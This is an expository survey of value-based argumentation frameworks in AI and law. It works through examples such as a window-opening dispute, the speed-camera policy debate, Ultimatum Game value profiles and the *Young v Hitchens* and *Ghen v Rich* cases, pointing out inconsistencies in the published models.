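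The word "tend" matters for sign reversals. Suppose the occupant says that coolness positively influences comfort. This supports opening the window at 27 degrees, but also at 19, where she is wrong. She then has to add an exception for cold rooms or replace coolness with closeness to 21 degrees. Her opponent can use the method to expose the mistake, but someone has to notice it first.

Van der Weide and colleagues adapt the value-based framework for an agent who has arguments on both sides. An argument can use several perspectives, and when two arguments conflict, the agent ignores the perspectives they share. Argument A's attack on argument B fails only if B uses a remaining perspective that the agent ranks above all of A's remaining perspectives. For example, an agent called Alpha, who ranks costs above fun and fun above comfort, is choosing between staying in the suburbs and buying a house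 in the centre for $220,000. The new house would be more fun, but staying is cheaper and quieter. The argument from costs defeats the argument from fun, so Alpha stays.

Van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with such a ranking would prefer saving even one dollar to any gain in centrality. They suggest that adding distances between attribute values might solve the problem.

### Attacking the label itself

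Verheij uses a logical language called DefLog, in which people can argue about whether one claim supports or attacks another. The sentence p → q means that p supports q, and p → ×q means that p attacks q. Since these are ordinary sentences, other claims can support or attack them in turn. For example, a witness's statement that Peter shot George supports the claim that he did. If the witness is untrustworthy, this is a reason to reject the support, and it leaves open whether Peter fired:

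untrustworthy → ×(testimony → Peter shot George)

Verheij translates a value-based framework into DefLog in three steps. He writes each attack as a sentence, then adds a sentence for the value that each argument promotes, then lets an audience's preference attack any attack that it would cause to fail. With H for the argument for the holiday and C for the argument for the car, Sarah's case becomes:

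- C → ×H
- H → relaxation, and C → motoring
- (relaxation > motoring) → ×(C → ×H)

Ruth ranks the values as Sarah does but finds holidays exhausting. No ranking could represent this, but DefLog can:

holidays exhaust Ruth → ×(H → relaxation)

Verheij represents different audiences by assuming different preference sentences. If the modeller similarly assumes "holidays exhaust Ruth" only when evaluating the arguments with Ruth as the audience, the holiday promotes relaxation for Sarah but not for Ruth.

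Verheij's translation needs one more change before this affects Ruth's decision. The sentence that protects H from the objection about the car depends only on her preference for relaxation over motoring, so it still protects H after she has shown that the holiday would not relax her. The modeller has to make the protection depend on the label too, so that H loses the protection when the label is defeated.

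Verheij treats promoting a value as supporting it and demoting a value as attacking it. Nested sentences can therefore represent the sign reversal of the blood-thinning drug:

- clot → (drug → life)
- bleeding → (drug → ×life)

For a patient with only one of the conditions, the drug supports or attacks life as it should. For a patient with both, DefLog leaves the question undetermined unless somebody adds a reason for preferring one side. This is more informative than the "=" that the "wrongTreatment" rule gave such a patient, because "=" suggests that the drug makes no difference.

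Verheij's example is the Dutch policy of letting homeowners deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income. A supporter of free markets could say that the policy demotes a free housing market by inflating prices. The VVD long defended the deduction, although one might expect a liberal party to agree with this criticism. Verheij suggests that a key reason was that the deduction kept taxes low for people with high incomes. He represents the party's preference for low taxes as an attack on the claim that the deduction demotes a free market.

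This is a strange use of the preference, because wanting low taxes is no reason to think that the deduction doesn't affect house prices. A VVD politician could accept that it distorts the market and still think it worthwhile. To attack the label, she would need a claim about housing, such as that builders respond to the higher demand and bring prices back down. DefLog can express either position, but in Verheij's diagram a politician who accepts the distortion makes the same attack as one who denies it.

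In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon also allow arguments about which values an argument promotes and how to rank values. They add these as a second level of arguments about the original ones, and prove that the combined system can be rewritten as one of Dung's frameworks.

### Filtering premises through an agent's values

Values can also influence which arguments people put forward in the first place. Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, start from the observation that people select the claims that suit their values and build their arguments from those. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), add this selection to ASPIC+, a system that constructs arguments from premises and rules. They use two functions:

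- ValLimit(agent, value) is the lowest weight that the agent will accept for that value.
- ValProp(agent, value, proposition) is the weight that the agent gives the proposition for that value.

An agent keeps a proposition only if its weight reaches the limit for every value. A question mark in place of a weight or limit means the agent is indifferent, and the proposition passes for that value. Zurek and Wyner compare the limit to a person's standards for coffee. Somebody with a low limit for taste will drink any cup, including the bad ones that somebody with a high limit would send back.

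In an example from Wallner and colleagues, two agents consider one proposition and two values. The first agent has limits of 2 and 1 for the two values and gives the proposition weights of 3 and 2, so she keeps it. The second has limits of 1 and 3 and gives it a weight of 2 for both values. He rejects it because 2 is below his limit of 3 for the second value.

Both agents give the proposition a weight of 2 for the second value, so they agree on how well it serves that value but disagree about how strict to be. Mary and Jane could have the opposite kind of disagreement. If both had a limit of 2 for happiness, but Mary gave "we live in different countries" a weight of 1 and Jane gave it 3, Mary would reject the proposition and Jane would keep it because they assess its effect on happiness differently. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) likewise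 distinguishes, in a model of decisions, an agent's general view of a value from the agent's assessment of a particular proposition.

The two functions separate the two kinds of disagreement within the model, but an opponent can't see either function. Wallner and colleagues treat weights and limits as private because people often don't know which values lie behind someone's argument. Jane could therefore see that Mary rejects the premise without knowing whether to reassure her about living apart or persuade her to be less demanding about happiness. Wallner and colleagues leave to future work how one agent might persuade another to change a weight.

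If a proposition fails the filter, the agent drops it, adds its negation as a premise and discards any rule open to challenge that depends on it. This is reasonable for a proposal that somebody finds immoral, but less reasonable for a factual claim. An agent who dislikes the claim that house prices are rising would start arguing that they are not. The filter describes how people with strong values may argue, and Zurek and Wyner say that they do not consider whether the propositions that pass are true. Wallner and colleagues limit the problem by exempting axioms, the premises that nobody may challenge, so a modeller can protect agreed facts by making them axioms.

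Weights depend on the agent, the value and the proposition, but not on the state. If the proposition is "the window is open", the occupant has to give it the same weight for comfort whether the room starts at 27 degrees or 19. Using separate propositions for a hot room and a cold one would again put the circumstances in the name.

Wallner and colleagues determine what a group accepts by calculating each agent's grounded extension and taking the arguments that appear in all of them. The grounded extension, the most cautious of Dung's sets, starts with the arguments that nothing defeats and adds only those that the arguments already in it defend.

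The agents may share a conclusion without sharing any reason for it. In one example, a and b are each a reason to reject c, and c is a reason to reject d. One agent's values exclude b, so she uses a to reject c and accepts d. The other's values exclude a, so he uses b instead. They both accept d, but the set {d} can't defend itself against c, because the agents share neither a nor b. Wallner and colleagues prove that the set of arguments accepted by both agents never contains a conflict, but it may not be admissible.

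### Whether to reveal a secret cigarette

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) use the same weights and limits but reject this way of reaching a joint decision. Suppose a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The pedestrian has a very strong reason for swerving, and the car's owner a weak reason against it. Each may accept only their own argument, so the intersection of the arguments they accept can be empty even though the right decision is obvious. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues therefore call the method too conservative for moral questions and compare the strength of people's reasons instead.

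The comparison comes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, according to which an action is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and for reasons that anyone in their position could give. Objections aren't added together, so many people with weak reasons can't outweigh one person with a strong one.

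In the worked example, a household assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is talking to someone else, perhaps the smoker's partner, and has to decide whether to reveal the secret. Each person has a limit of 2 for both values.

| Value | Weight for the smoker | Weight for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

Unlike Wallner and colleagues, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues apply the filter to each combination of person and value separately. The partner's weight for privacy is below the limit, so it provides no reason. The other three weights pass, but a weight becomes an argument only if a rule connects it to the decision:

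- If the information is about someone and is going to somebody else, and that person considers it sensitive, the assistant should not reveal it.
- If the person it is about has consented, the privacy rule does not apply.
- If someone would receive the information and it matters to their autonomy, the assistant should reveal it.

The smoker has not consented, so the privacy rule gives an argument against revealing the secret, with a weight of 3. Revealing it would let the partner make better-informed choices, so the autonomy rule gives an argument for revealing it, with a weight of 2. The smoker's own weight for autonomy produces no argument, because the smoker would not be receiving the information. The privacy argument outweighs the autonomy argument, so the assistant keeps the secret.

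The rules let the circumstances affect the decision even though the weights stay fixed. If the smoker had consented, only the argument from autonomy would remain, and the assistant would reveal the secret. A modeller could represent the window similarly, with one rule that makes the occupant's concern for comfort a reason to open it when she is too hot, and another that makes it a reason not to when she is too cold. Her reason would be equally strong in both cases.

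The result also depends on comparing the smoker's 3 with the partner's 2, which assumes that both people use the numbers in the same way. If the partner's weight for autonomy were also 3, each argument would defeat the other and the assistant would have no verdict. If the scale went up to 4 and the partner claimed a 4, the assistant would reveal the secret. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that agents could manipulate their preferences to control which arguments win. They expect that the system's designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context. That would make it harder for the partner to exaggerate, but the designers would then have to decide how much the secret matters to each person.

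### Settling a lasting disagreement

Suppose the room is at 19 degrees and neither the occupant nor the visitor will give way. Promotion rules and perspectives produce a separate decision for each person. That is enough for Mary and Jane, who can make different choices, but the occupant and visitor need a joint decision about whether the window is open or closed. In DefLog, if both people's claims are about a single value called comfort, the status of that value is undetermined. Keeping only the arguments that both people accept leaves none for either option.

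Comparing weights produces a decision. Suppose each person's weight is the number of degrees by which opening the window moves the room towards or away from their ideal. At 19 degrees, opening it would move the room 4 degrees away from the occupant's ideal and 2 degrees towards the visitor's, so the window stays closed. At 23 degrees, opening it makes no difference to the occupant and brings the room 4 degrees closer to the visitor's ideal, so it should be opened. The occupant's weight is therefore 4 in the first state and 0 in the second, which ValProp allows only if the modeller uses a different proposition for each state.

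| Approach | Can people challenge the label? | Does the label depend on the state? | Who settles a lasting disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Bench-Capon | yes, by proposing another promotion rule | yes | nobody; each agent uses their own rules |
| Van der Weide and colleagues | yes, by attacking what the value is said to consist of | yes | nobody; each agent uses their own perspectives |
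| Verheij | yes, with any argument for or against it | if the modeller adds the condition | the audience's preferences, if they apply |
| Wallner and colleagues | no, the weights are private | no | everyone; each agent has a veto |
| Marcos-Vidal and colleagues | no, only the rules that use the weights | only through the rules | whoever has the strongest reason, on weights that designers usually set |

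The approaches that let people argue about a label have no rule for what to do if the argument never ends. The approach that reliably reaches a decision when reasons differ in strength takes the labels as given. A modeller could combine them by letting people argue about the weights first and then comparing the weights that remain. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest something similar when they propose extending their framework to a dialogue in which agents challenge one another and revise their positions.

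Sometimes people can act together without settling the disagreement. Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon (2024) discuss concurring opinions, in which a judge agrees with the court's decision but gives a different reason for it. The concurring judge need not attack the majority's argument, and a court may rely on the concurring opinion in a later case. The occupant and the visitor are in a similar position at 27 degrees. Both want the window open, she to bring the room closer to 21 and he to bring it closer to 16, and they need not discuss the difference until the room has cooled.

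## Allowing for later consequences and other people's choices

Opening the window at 27 degrees promotes comfort for both the occupant and the visitor. But suppose the catch is broken and nobody can close the window again. The room will cool to 23 degrees, then 19, then 15, and stay there, leaving the occupant as far from her ideal as when she started. The first transition still gets a plus for comfort, because δ compares only the states immediately before and after it.

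A label can also mislead because the next transition may depend on other people, such as the colleague with the heater.

### Looking more than one step ahead

In *Taking the Long View* (2014), Atkinson and Bench-Capon added four effects that depend on what can happen later. Their earlier types of goal depend only on whether a proposition is true before and after one transition.

| The action | What happens to the proposition | Example |
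|---|---|---|
| ensures it | it could have gone either way, but will now become true for good | Opening the window with the broken catch ensures that the room will be cold. |
| prevents it | it could have gone either way, but will now never be true | Missing the last train prevents a traveller from getting home tonight. |
| enables it | it is still false, but the next step can make it true | Buying a ticket enables her to board the train. |
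| risks losing it | it is still true, but the next step can make it false | Putting her ticket down on a bench risks her losing it. |

Each effect can be a reason for or against acting. For example, taking Carla's insulin ensures her death if nobody can pay for more, but only risks it if somebody can.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a chess player who can force a draw at once by repeating moves. She could instead play a safe move, which keeps the draw available and gives her an easy win if her opponent blunders. Or she could unbalance the position, after which the better player will win.

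| Move | Immediate effect | Possible later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | saves time | none |
| Safe | costs time | satisfaction, if the opponent blunders |
| Adventurous | excitement, but costs time | satisfaction if she wins; dissatisfaction and regret if she loses |

If she looks only one move ahead, she has no reason to play the safe move, because it just uses up time. Looking two moves ahead, she sees that it makes a win possible without risking a loss, so she should prefer it to the draw if she ranks satisfaction above time. Whether she should play the adventurous move depends on her ranking and on how likely she is to outplay her opponent.

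The formal definition of "enables" requires the proposition to be true in the next state, but in the chess example the opponent may reply correctly and the win may never come. The example works only if "true in the next state" means true in at least one of the possible next states.

When an action first promotes a value and later harms it, as with the broken catch, ranking the values can't settle the choice between the arguments for and against it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest comparing the kinds of reason instead, since a risk is a weaker reason than a certainty. They left the details to future work.

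As in the insulin case, a reason has to hold in every state the agent might be in. An occupant who can't tell whether the room is at 27 or 19 degrees therefore has no argument from comfort for opening the window.

### Judging a whole plan

Luo and colleagues evaluate sequences of actions. They use a modal logic, which adds operators to ordinary logic. In theirs, □α φ means that φ will be true after action α. A plan is a sequence α₁, …, αₙ that achieves the agent's goal p, so that □α₁ … □αₙ p is true in the starting state. They then write

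s ⊨₊ᵥ □α₁ … □αₙ p

when the plan achieves the goal from state s and at least one of its steps promotes v. The version with a minus requires at least one step that demotes v.

Their robot has three plans for reaching the pharmacy. One of them involves stepping into water, which is bad for a robot.

| Plan | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Short cut through the neighbour's garden | nothing | privacy |
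| Ordinary path, then cross away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
| Ordinary path, then the crosswalk, then through water | privacy, safety | good condition |

Each value that a plan promotes gives an argument for it, and each value it demotes gives an argument against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. Luo and colleagues rank safety first, then good condition, then privacy. Under this ranking, the argument from safety defeats the objection about water, so the robot uses the crosswalk.

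A different ranking can leave the robot with no plan. Suppose the robot puts good condition first, then safety, then privacy. The objection about water defeats both arguments for the third plan, and the objection about safety defeats the only argument for the second. There is no argument for the short cut, since it promotes no value, even though it looks like the obvious choice because it demotes only privacy, the least important value.

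The modeller could add the user's health as a value that all three plans promote. That works if health ranks above privacy and below the other two values. If health ranks first, each plan has an argument that defeats every objection to that plan, so the three plans tie.

A plan can also promote and demote the same value. If the occupant has to cool her room from 27 degrees to 15 to store some wine, she opens the window three times. The first opening promotes comfort and the third demotes it, so comfort gives one argument for the plan and one against, and these arguments defeat each other. The result would be the same if nine steps promoted comfort and one demoted it, because the logic records only whether a plan has at least one step of each kind.

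*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) instead expresses values as formulas about the whole sequence of states, using operators such as X ("in the next state") and F ("eventually"). These formulas can express the farmer's rule against revisiting an earlier arrangement, which δ cannot represent. For each arrangement a, the formula ¬F(a ∧ XFa) means that he is never in a and then in a again later. The states don't need to include a list of his earlier arrangements.

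### The speed-camera debate

The robot acts alone, but a government introducing a policy has to consider how the public will respond. In the 2011 paper *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues work through a British example about reducing road deaths.

They build the model in four stages, each prompted by the kind of response a public consultation might attract. In the first, speed cameras make motorists slow down, and slower driving reduces deaths. Even in this simple model, one label depends on the starting state. If motorists speed despite the cameras, the value of life is unaffected at the start, when deaths are already high, but demoted if deaths have fallen.

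Then critics doubt that speed causes deaths, so the modellers add nature as an agent whose action determines whether there are fewer accidents. Supporters reply that obeying the law is good in itself, which adds the value of compliance. The third stage adds the budget and a rival policy, driver education. Education costs more than the government has, but the modellers assume that it always reduces deaths, because better drivers can cope with higher speeds. Finally, civil liberties groups object that cameras intrude on privacy, which adds the value of freedom.

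The published versions are inconsistent about where some joint actions lead. The tables in both the 2011 paper and the handbook chapter by Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the initial state, q₀, as the result when the government installs cameras and motorists keep speeding. This can't be right, because privacy is respected in q₀, and the figures and arguments use q₄ instead. The chapter also gives both q₅ and q₆ as the result when motorists slow down but accidents don't fall. Deaths have fallen in q₅, so the result must be q₆. The version used here includes both corrections.

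| Government | Motorists | Deaths | Next state | Promoted | Demoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | keep speeding | stay high | q₀ | none | none |
| installs cameras | keep speeding | stay high | q₄ | budget | freedom |
| installs cameras | slow down | fall | q₅ | life, compliance | freedom |
| installs cameras | slow down | stay high | q₆ | compliance | freedom |
| educates drivers | slow down | fall | q₂ | life, compliance | budget |
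| educates drivers | keep speeding | fall | q₃ | life | budget |

Cameras promote the budget only when they fail to slow anyone down, because the government then collects more in fines than it expected.

The labels give arguments for and against each policy, and factual objections come first, as in the insulin case. The argument for cameras as a source of revenue is defeated if motorists will slow down, and the arguments that cameras will save lives or increase compliance are defeated if they won't. Atkinson and colleagues settle such factual questions outside the model, using pilot studies or accident statistics, and then apply the ranking.

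The next table gives the results for five rankings, with L for life, B for budget, F for freedom and C for compliance. The column headings describe what would happen if the government installed cameras.

| Ranking | Motorists slow down, deaths fall | Motorists slow down, deaths stay high | Motorists keep speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| B > L > F > C | cameras | nothing | cameras, for revenue |
| B > F > L > C | nothing | nothing | cameras, for revenue |
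| F > B > L > C | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| F > L > B > C | education | education | education |
| L > B > F > C | cameras or education | education | education |

The third row contradicts both publications, which conclude that this ranking favours education. The argument for education is based on life and the objection to it on budget. This audience ranks budget above life, so the objection succeeds under the publications' own definition of defeat. The objection based on freedom likewise defeats the argument for cameras, so the government does nothing. Swapping life and budget gives the fourth row, which does favour education and may be the intended ranking.

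In the second row, the government installs cameras only if they don't work. Under its ranking, it will give up privacy to raise money but not to save lives.

In the last row, cameras and education tie when both would save lives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose education because the government would not have to override the objection from freedom. But it would have to override the objection from the budget. The ranking of those two values would be a better tiebreaker, and here it favours cameras. If the government has enough spare money to pay for education, the budget objection disappears and their choice makes sense.

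The final entry in that row needs an attack that is missing from the published list, between the argument for cameras as a source of revenue and the argument for education to save lives. The government can take only one action at a time, but without this attack the audience would accept and act on both arguments.

Atkinson and colleagues also consider someone who thinks that speed is harmless and proposes abolishing speed limits. In their model this promotes compliance, because without a limit nobody can be speeding. The promotion rule for compliance depends only on whether speeding has stopped, so obeying the law and repealing it promote compliance equally.

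### Allowing for others without knowing their values

A government that ranks the values B > L > F > C should install cameras in two of the three cases, but it has to decide before it knows which case it is in. In the 2007 approach, the government would choose the transition it wanted and then defend the assumption that motorists would act as that transition requires. The 2014 version puts the burden on the objector, who has to argue from the motorists' own values that they would act differently. Both approaches require someone to know what the motorists believe and care about.

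Atkinson and Bench-Capon removed this requirement in 2018. Their method starts with the agent's own action, α, and collects every joint action that includes it. Let j₀ be the one the agent hopes for, j_w the worst one for her, and p the probability of j₀. The utility u of each joint action is the weighted sum described earlier, calculated with the agent's own weights. The expected utility of α is then

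eu(α) = p × u(j₀) + (1 − p) × u(j_w).

She can calculate the result for every value of p from 0 to 1 and see whether the best action changes, so she doesn't have to settle on one value.

Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player nothing. The table shows each player's gain or loss relative to 1, the amount a player can guarantee by defecting.

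| First player | If the second player cooperates | If the second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | first +2, second +2 | first −1, second +4 |
| defects | first +4, second −1 | first 0, second 0 |

Cooperating promotes the first player's money in one case and demotes it in the other. Suppose she gives her own money a weight of 1 and the second player's money a weight of w. Then

eu(cooperate) = p(2 + 2w) + (1 − p)(4w − 1)

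eu(defect) = p(4 − w).

If w is 0, these are 3p − 1 and 4p, so she should defect however likely the other player is to cooperate. If w is 0.5, they are 1 + 2p and 3.5p, so she should cooperate when p is below two thirds and defect when it is higher. She should always defect if w is below a quarter and always cooperate if it is above two thirds, so her choice depends on p only between those weights.

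Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn such results into three kinds of argument. The strongest is that an action is best for every value of p. A weaker one is that the action is best for some range of p, and an opponent can ask why p should be in that range. The weakest is that the action's expected utility is always positive, which shows that the action does no harm but not that it is the best choice. An opponent can also challenge the weights or add a value. With w at 0.5, for example, a player who would feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator may have reason to cooperate whatever p is.

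The method no longer requires assumptions about other people's values, but unless one action is always best, it still requires a judgment about what they are likely to do. When an action has more than two possible outcomes, the method also gives only a lower bound on expected utility, because it treats every outcome other than the hoped-for one as the worst. Suppose cameras are worth 10 if they save lives, 4 if they only raise money and −2 if they do neither, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The cameras' expected utility is 5.8, but the formula gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8. If education is certain to be worth 4, a government using the formula would wrongly choose education.

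### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer receives some money and offers a share to a responder. They divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. People who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer would offer as little as possible.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain refusals by giving the responder a threshold for what counts as fair. A responder with a threshold of 20 per cent can happily accept an offer of 30 per cent. A responder with a threshold of 40 per cent finds the same offer insulting, so accepting it demotes his contentment and refusing it restores his pride. He refuses if he ranks his contentment above his money.

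The 2018 version fixes the threshold at 35 per cent and represents differences between responders only through the probability of acceptance. The values are generosity, equality, and each player's money and contentment.

| Offer | If accepted | If refused |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (over 50%) | + both players' money, generosity, responder's contentment; − equality | + generosity; − proposer's money and contentment |
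| Equal (50%) | + both players' money, generosity, responder's contentment | + generosity; − proposer's money and contentment |
| Fair (35–50%) | + both players' money; − equality | − proposer's money |
| Low (under 35%) | + both players' money, proposer's contentment; − equality, responder's contentment | − proposer's money and contentment |

In ultimatum game experiments, people rarely play as if they cared only about money. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40 per cent, and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, also reports an average offer of 40 per cent and finds that most responders refuse offers of 20 per cent or less.

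Most of these players were students. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports games played in 15 small-scale societies, usually with a day or two's wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara of Indonesia. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, including many low ones, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused even offers of more than half.

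Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people gained from cooperating in their work and how much they relied on markets. Together, the measures explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between groups. Atkinson and Bench-Capon turned them into weights on values and added a "solitary" profile for people who neither cooperate nor trade much.

| Society | Weights | Offer the model gives | Most common offer | Average offer |
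|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamelara, who hunt whales in large crews | generosity 1, own money 0.3 | equal | 50% | 58% |
| Orma of Kenya, who trade | responder's contentment 1, own money 0.3 | equal | 50% | 44% |
| Machiguenga, who work within the family | own money 0.3 | low | 15% and 25% | 26% |

The handbook chapter says that these profiles "predicted" behaviour very close to the observed results. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights after reading the study, and the 2018 paper acknowledges that the profiles reflect their own opinions of each society's values. The profiles also restate an explanation that Henrich and colleagues had already drawn from the same offers. The close match therefore shows that the model can reproduce the pattern, but not that it could have forecast it.

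The pattern is also easy to reproduce, because an even split was the most common offer, or tied for it, in 11 of the 18 groups that Henrich and colleagues list. The model's equal offers also depend on where the modellers set the thresholds for generosity and for the responder's contentment. Both values get a plus at 50 per cent but not at 40. If both thresholds had been 35 per cent, the Lamelara and Orma profiles would have produced fair offers instead, because the proposer could have satisfied the same value and kept more money.

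The Tsimané are a further check, since they are not among the three chosen cases. Henrich and colleagues rank them with the Machiguenga as the groups that cooperate least in their work, which suggests that they fit the solitary profile and would make low offers. About half of their offers were 30 per cent or less. But the average was 37 per cent and an even split was among the most common offers, even though nobody refused an offer.

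Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a shared profile for the Gnau and Au, which gives a fair offer if the probability of acceptance is below 0.4 and a low offer if it is higher. They say this fits because the Gnau refused more offers than the Au and most often offered 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the Au. However, the Gnau accepted 60 per cent of offers and the Au 73 per cent. Both rates are above 0.4, so the profile gives low offers for both societies, which is wrong for the Gnau.

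A more basic problem is that the model uses the same probability of acceptance for every offer, although people are more likely to accept a generous offer than a mean one. Whatever that probability is, the model recommends a low offer to a proposer who cares only about money. But if responders accept half of all 20 per cent offers and every even split, the proposer earns an average of 40 per cent of the money by offering 20 per cent, and 50 per cent by offering half. A proposer who cares only about money should therefore split it evenly, so an even split can't show by itself which values a proposer holds.

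Atkinson and Bench-Capon propose a better test, in which researchers would establish people's values with a questionnaire before they play, then compare their offers with the model's. The researchers would also need to set the cut-offs for fairness and generosity in advance and estimate a separate probability of acceptance for each size of offer.

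## Telling a change of circumstances from a change of ranking

A change in someone's decision doesn't show whether her circumstances or her ranking of values changed. If the occupant opens her window at noon and keeps it shut in the evening, the room may have cooled, or she may have started to care more about quiet. Once the arguments, attacks and values of a value-based framework are fixed, only the ranking can still vary, so a modeller might represent the cooler room by a new ranking even if the occupant's priorities are the same.

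### Comfort on both sides

Consider two arguments that leave out the temperature:

- O: open the window, for comfort;
- K: keep the window shut, for comfort.

The occupant can't do both, so the arguments attack each other. She should accept O when the room is at 27 degrees and K when it is at 19, but no pair of rankings gives those two results.

O's attack on K fails for an audience only if that audience prefers K's value to O's. Both arguments have the value comfort, and no audience can prefer comfort to itself, so the attack succeeds. K's attack on O succeeds for the same reason. Every audience therefore has two preferred extensions, {O} and {K}, at every temperature, whatever other values the model contains and wherever comfort ranks among them. The theorem that guarantees a single preferred extension doesn't apply, since it covers only frameworks without cycles of attack within one value.

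Making the attack one-way doesn't help, because if only K attacks O, K defeats O for every audience and the window stays shut no matter how hot the room gets.

A modeller can get the right decisions for the wrong reasons by adding other values. Suppose she adds an argument for opening the window to get fresh air and another for keeping it shut for quiet. Each argument for opening attacks each argument for shutting, and vice versa. An audience that ranks fresh air first, then comfort, then quiet accepts both arguments for opening. An audience with the opposite ranking accepts both arguments for shutting. If the modeller uses the first ranking at 27 degrees and the second at 19, the occupant does the right thing at both temperatures. But the model now represents the occupant as caring much less about fresh air when the temperature falls. Using it would also lead to bad advice about other decisions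 that evening, such as whether to sit inside a stuffy café or on its noisy terrace.

### Adding facts or splitting the value

One repair is to add factual arguments. "It is 27 degrees" attacks K, and "it is 19 degrees" attacks O. Both have the value truth, which every audience ranks first, so whichever claim is accepted defeats the argument it attacks. The occupant accepts O in the hot room and K in the cold one without changing her ranking of values. At 23 degrees, where opening the window doesn't affect her comfort, "it is 23 degrees" can attack both O and K, leaving her no reason to open the window or to keep it closed.

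Ranking values does not settle which factual claim is correct, as with the claims about Carla's money, but here the occupant can read a thermometer. A more serious weakness is that a factual argument has the same effect on every audience, as with Ruth and Sarah. "It is 19 degrees" defeats O even for the visitor whose ideal is 16, although opening the window would make him more comfortable.

The other repair is to split comfort into two values, coolness for O and warmth for K. Every complete ranking now gives one answer. But the occupant has to rank coolness higher at 27 degrees and warmth higher at 19, so her ranking now depends on the temperature. If she packed for a skiing trip on a hot afternoon, she would rank coolness above warmth and leave her coat at home.

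Splitting a value is reasonable when the two parts are separate goods that someone could weigh differently while the circumstances stayed the same. The occupant's comfort and the visitor's comfort meet this condition, since the occupant might become more considerate while the room stayed at 19 degrees. Coolness and warmth do not, because her preference between them depends on the room's temperature.

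### A fishing net and a harpooned whale

Two court cases show the difference between new circumstances and a new ranking. In *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844), Young was a commercial fisherman who had almost closed a net of 140 fathoms, about 256 metres, in open water. Hitchens went in through the gap, spread his own net and took the trapped fish. The court found for Hitchens. In *Ghen v Rich* (Massachusetts, 1881), Ghen harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, where Ellis found it and sold it to Rich. By local custom, Ellis should have reported the find, and Ghen would then have identified his lance and paid Ellis a fee. The court found for Ghen.

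Bench-Capon and Modgil's *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* models seven cases about animals, including both disputes. The model has 24 arguments, but the analysis of these two cases depends mainly on seven of them.

| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The pursuer had a right to the animal. | none | none |
| B | The pursuer was not in possession of it. | clear law | A, T |
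| F | The pursuer had a right to pursue his livelihood. | economic activity | B |
| S | The defendant was competing with him. | economic activity | F |
| T | The competition was unfair. | economic activity | S |
| U | Courts should not regulate competition. | restraint | T |
| V | By an established whaling convention, the harpoon holds the whale. | restraint | B, U |

"Restraint" is short for the value that courts should not make law, which also covers respecting an industry's conventions. A is only the claim in dispute and ranks below everything else, so B's attack on it always succeeds.

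Bench-Capon and Modgil rank restraint above clear law and clear law above economic activity. In Young's case, nothing attacks U, so U defeats T. With T defeated, S defeats F. F could not have defeated B anyway, because clear law ranks above economic activity. B therefore defeats A, and Hitchens keeps the fish.

Ghen's case adds V. Nothing attacks V, and it has the same value as U, so it defeats U for every audience. V also defeats B, because restraint ranks above clear law. B was the only attacker of A, so Ghen wins under the same ranking under which Young lost. The model explains the two verdicts by the convention alone, without assuming that the courts, 37 years and an ocean apart, had different attitudes.

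Attitudes can change too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that opinion on regulating competition swings back and forth, so a later court might overturn *Young* by ranking economic activity above restraint. U's attack on T would then fail. But with the arguments in the table, economic activity must also rank above clear law, because B attacks T too and F has to defeat B. If it ranks above both, T defeats S, F defeats B, and Young wins.

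| | Arguments | Ranking | Accepted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Young v Hitchens* | A, B, F, S, T, U | restraint > clear law > economic activity | B, S, U | Hitchens |
| *Ghen v Rich* | the same, plus V | restraint > clear law > economic activity | A, F, T, V | Ghen |
| *Young* after a shift in attitudes | A, B, F, S, T, U | economic activity > restraint > clear law | A, F, T, U | Young |

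The pursuer wins in both of the last two rows, but the status of U shows what changed. In Ghen's case, V defeats U. After the shift in attitudes, U remains in the preferred extension as a principle that the court accepts but considers less important than the fisherman's livelihood.

The two changes also affect later cases differently. The whaling convention would not help a fisherman whose trade had no such convention, but a new ranking would.

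### Letting the context decide which attacks succeed

Sadowski and Chudziak represent changing circumstances directly, as a set of contexts. Their context-dependent argumentation framework also contains a set of arguments, the attacks between them and a defeat function, d. For each context and each attack, d returns 1 if the attack succeeds in that context and 0 if it fails. In their example, an argument from safety defeats an argument from cost during an incident but not during routine planning. Each context therefore produces one of Dung's frameworks, and the model doesn't include values.

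For the window, the contexts can be three temperatures.

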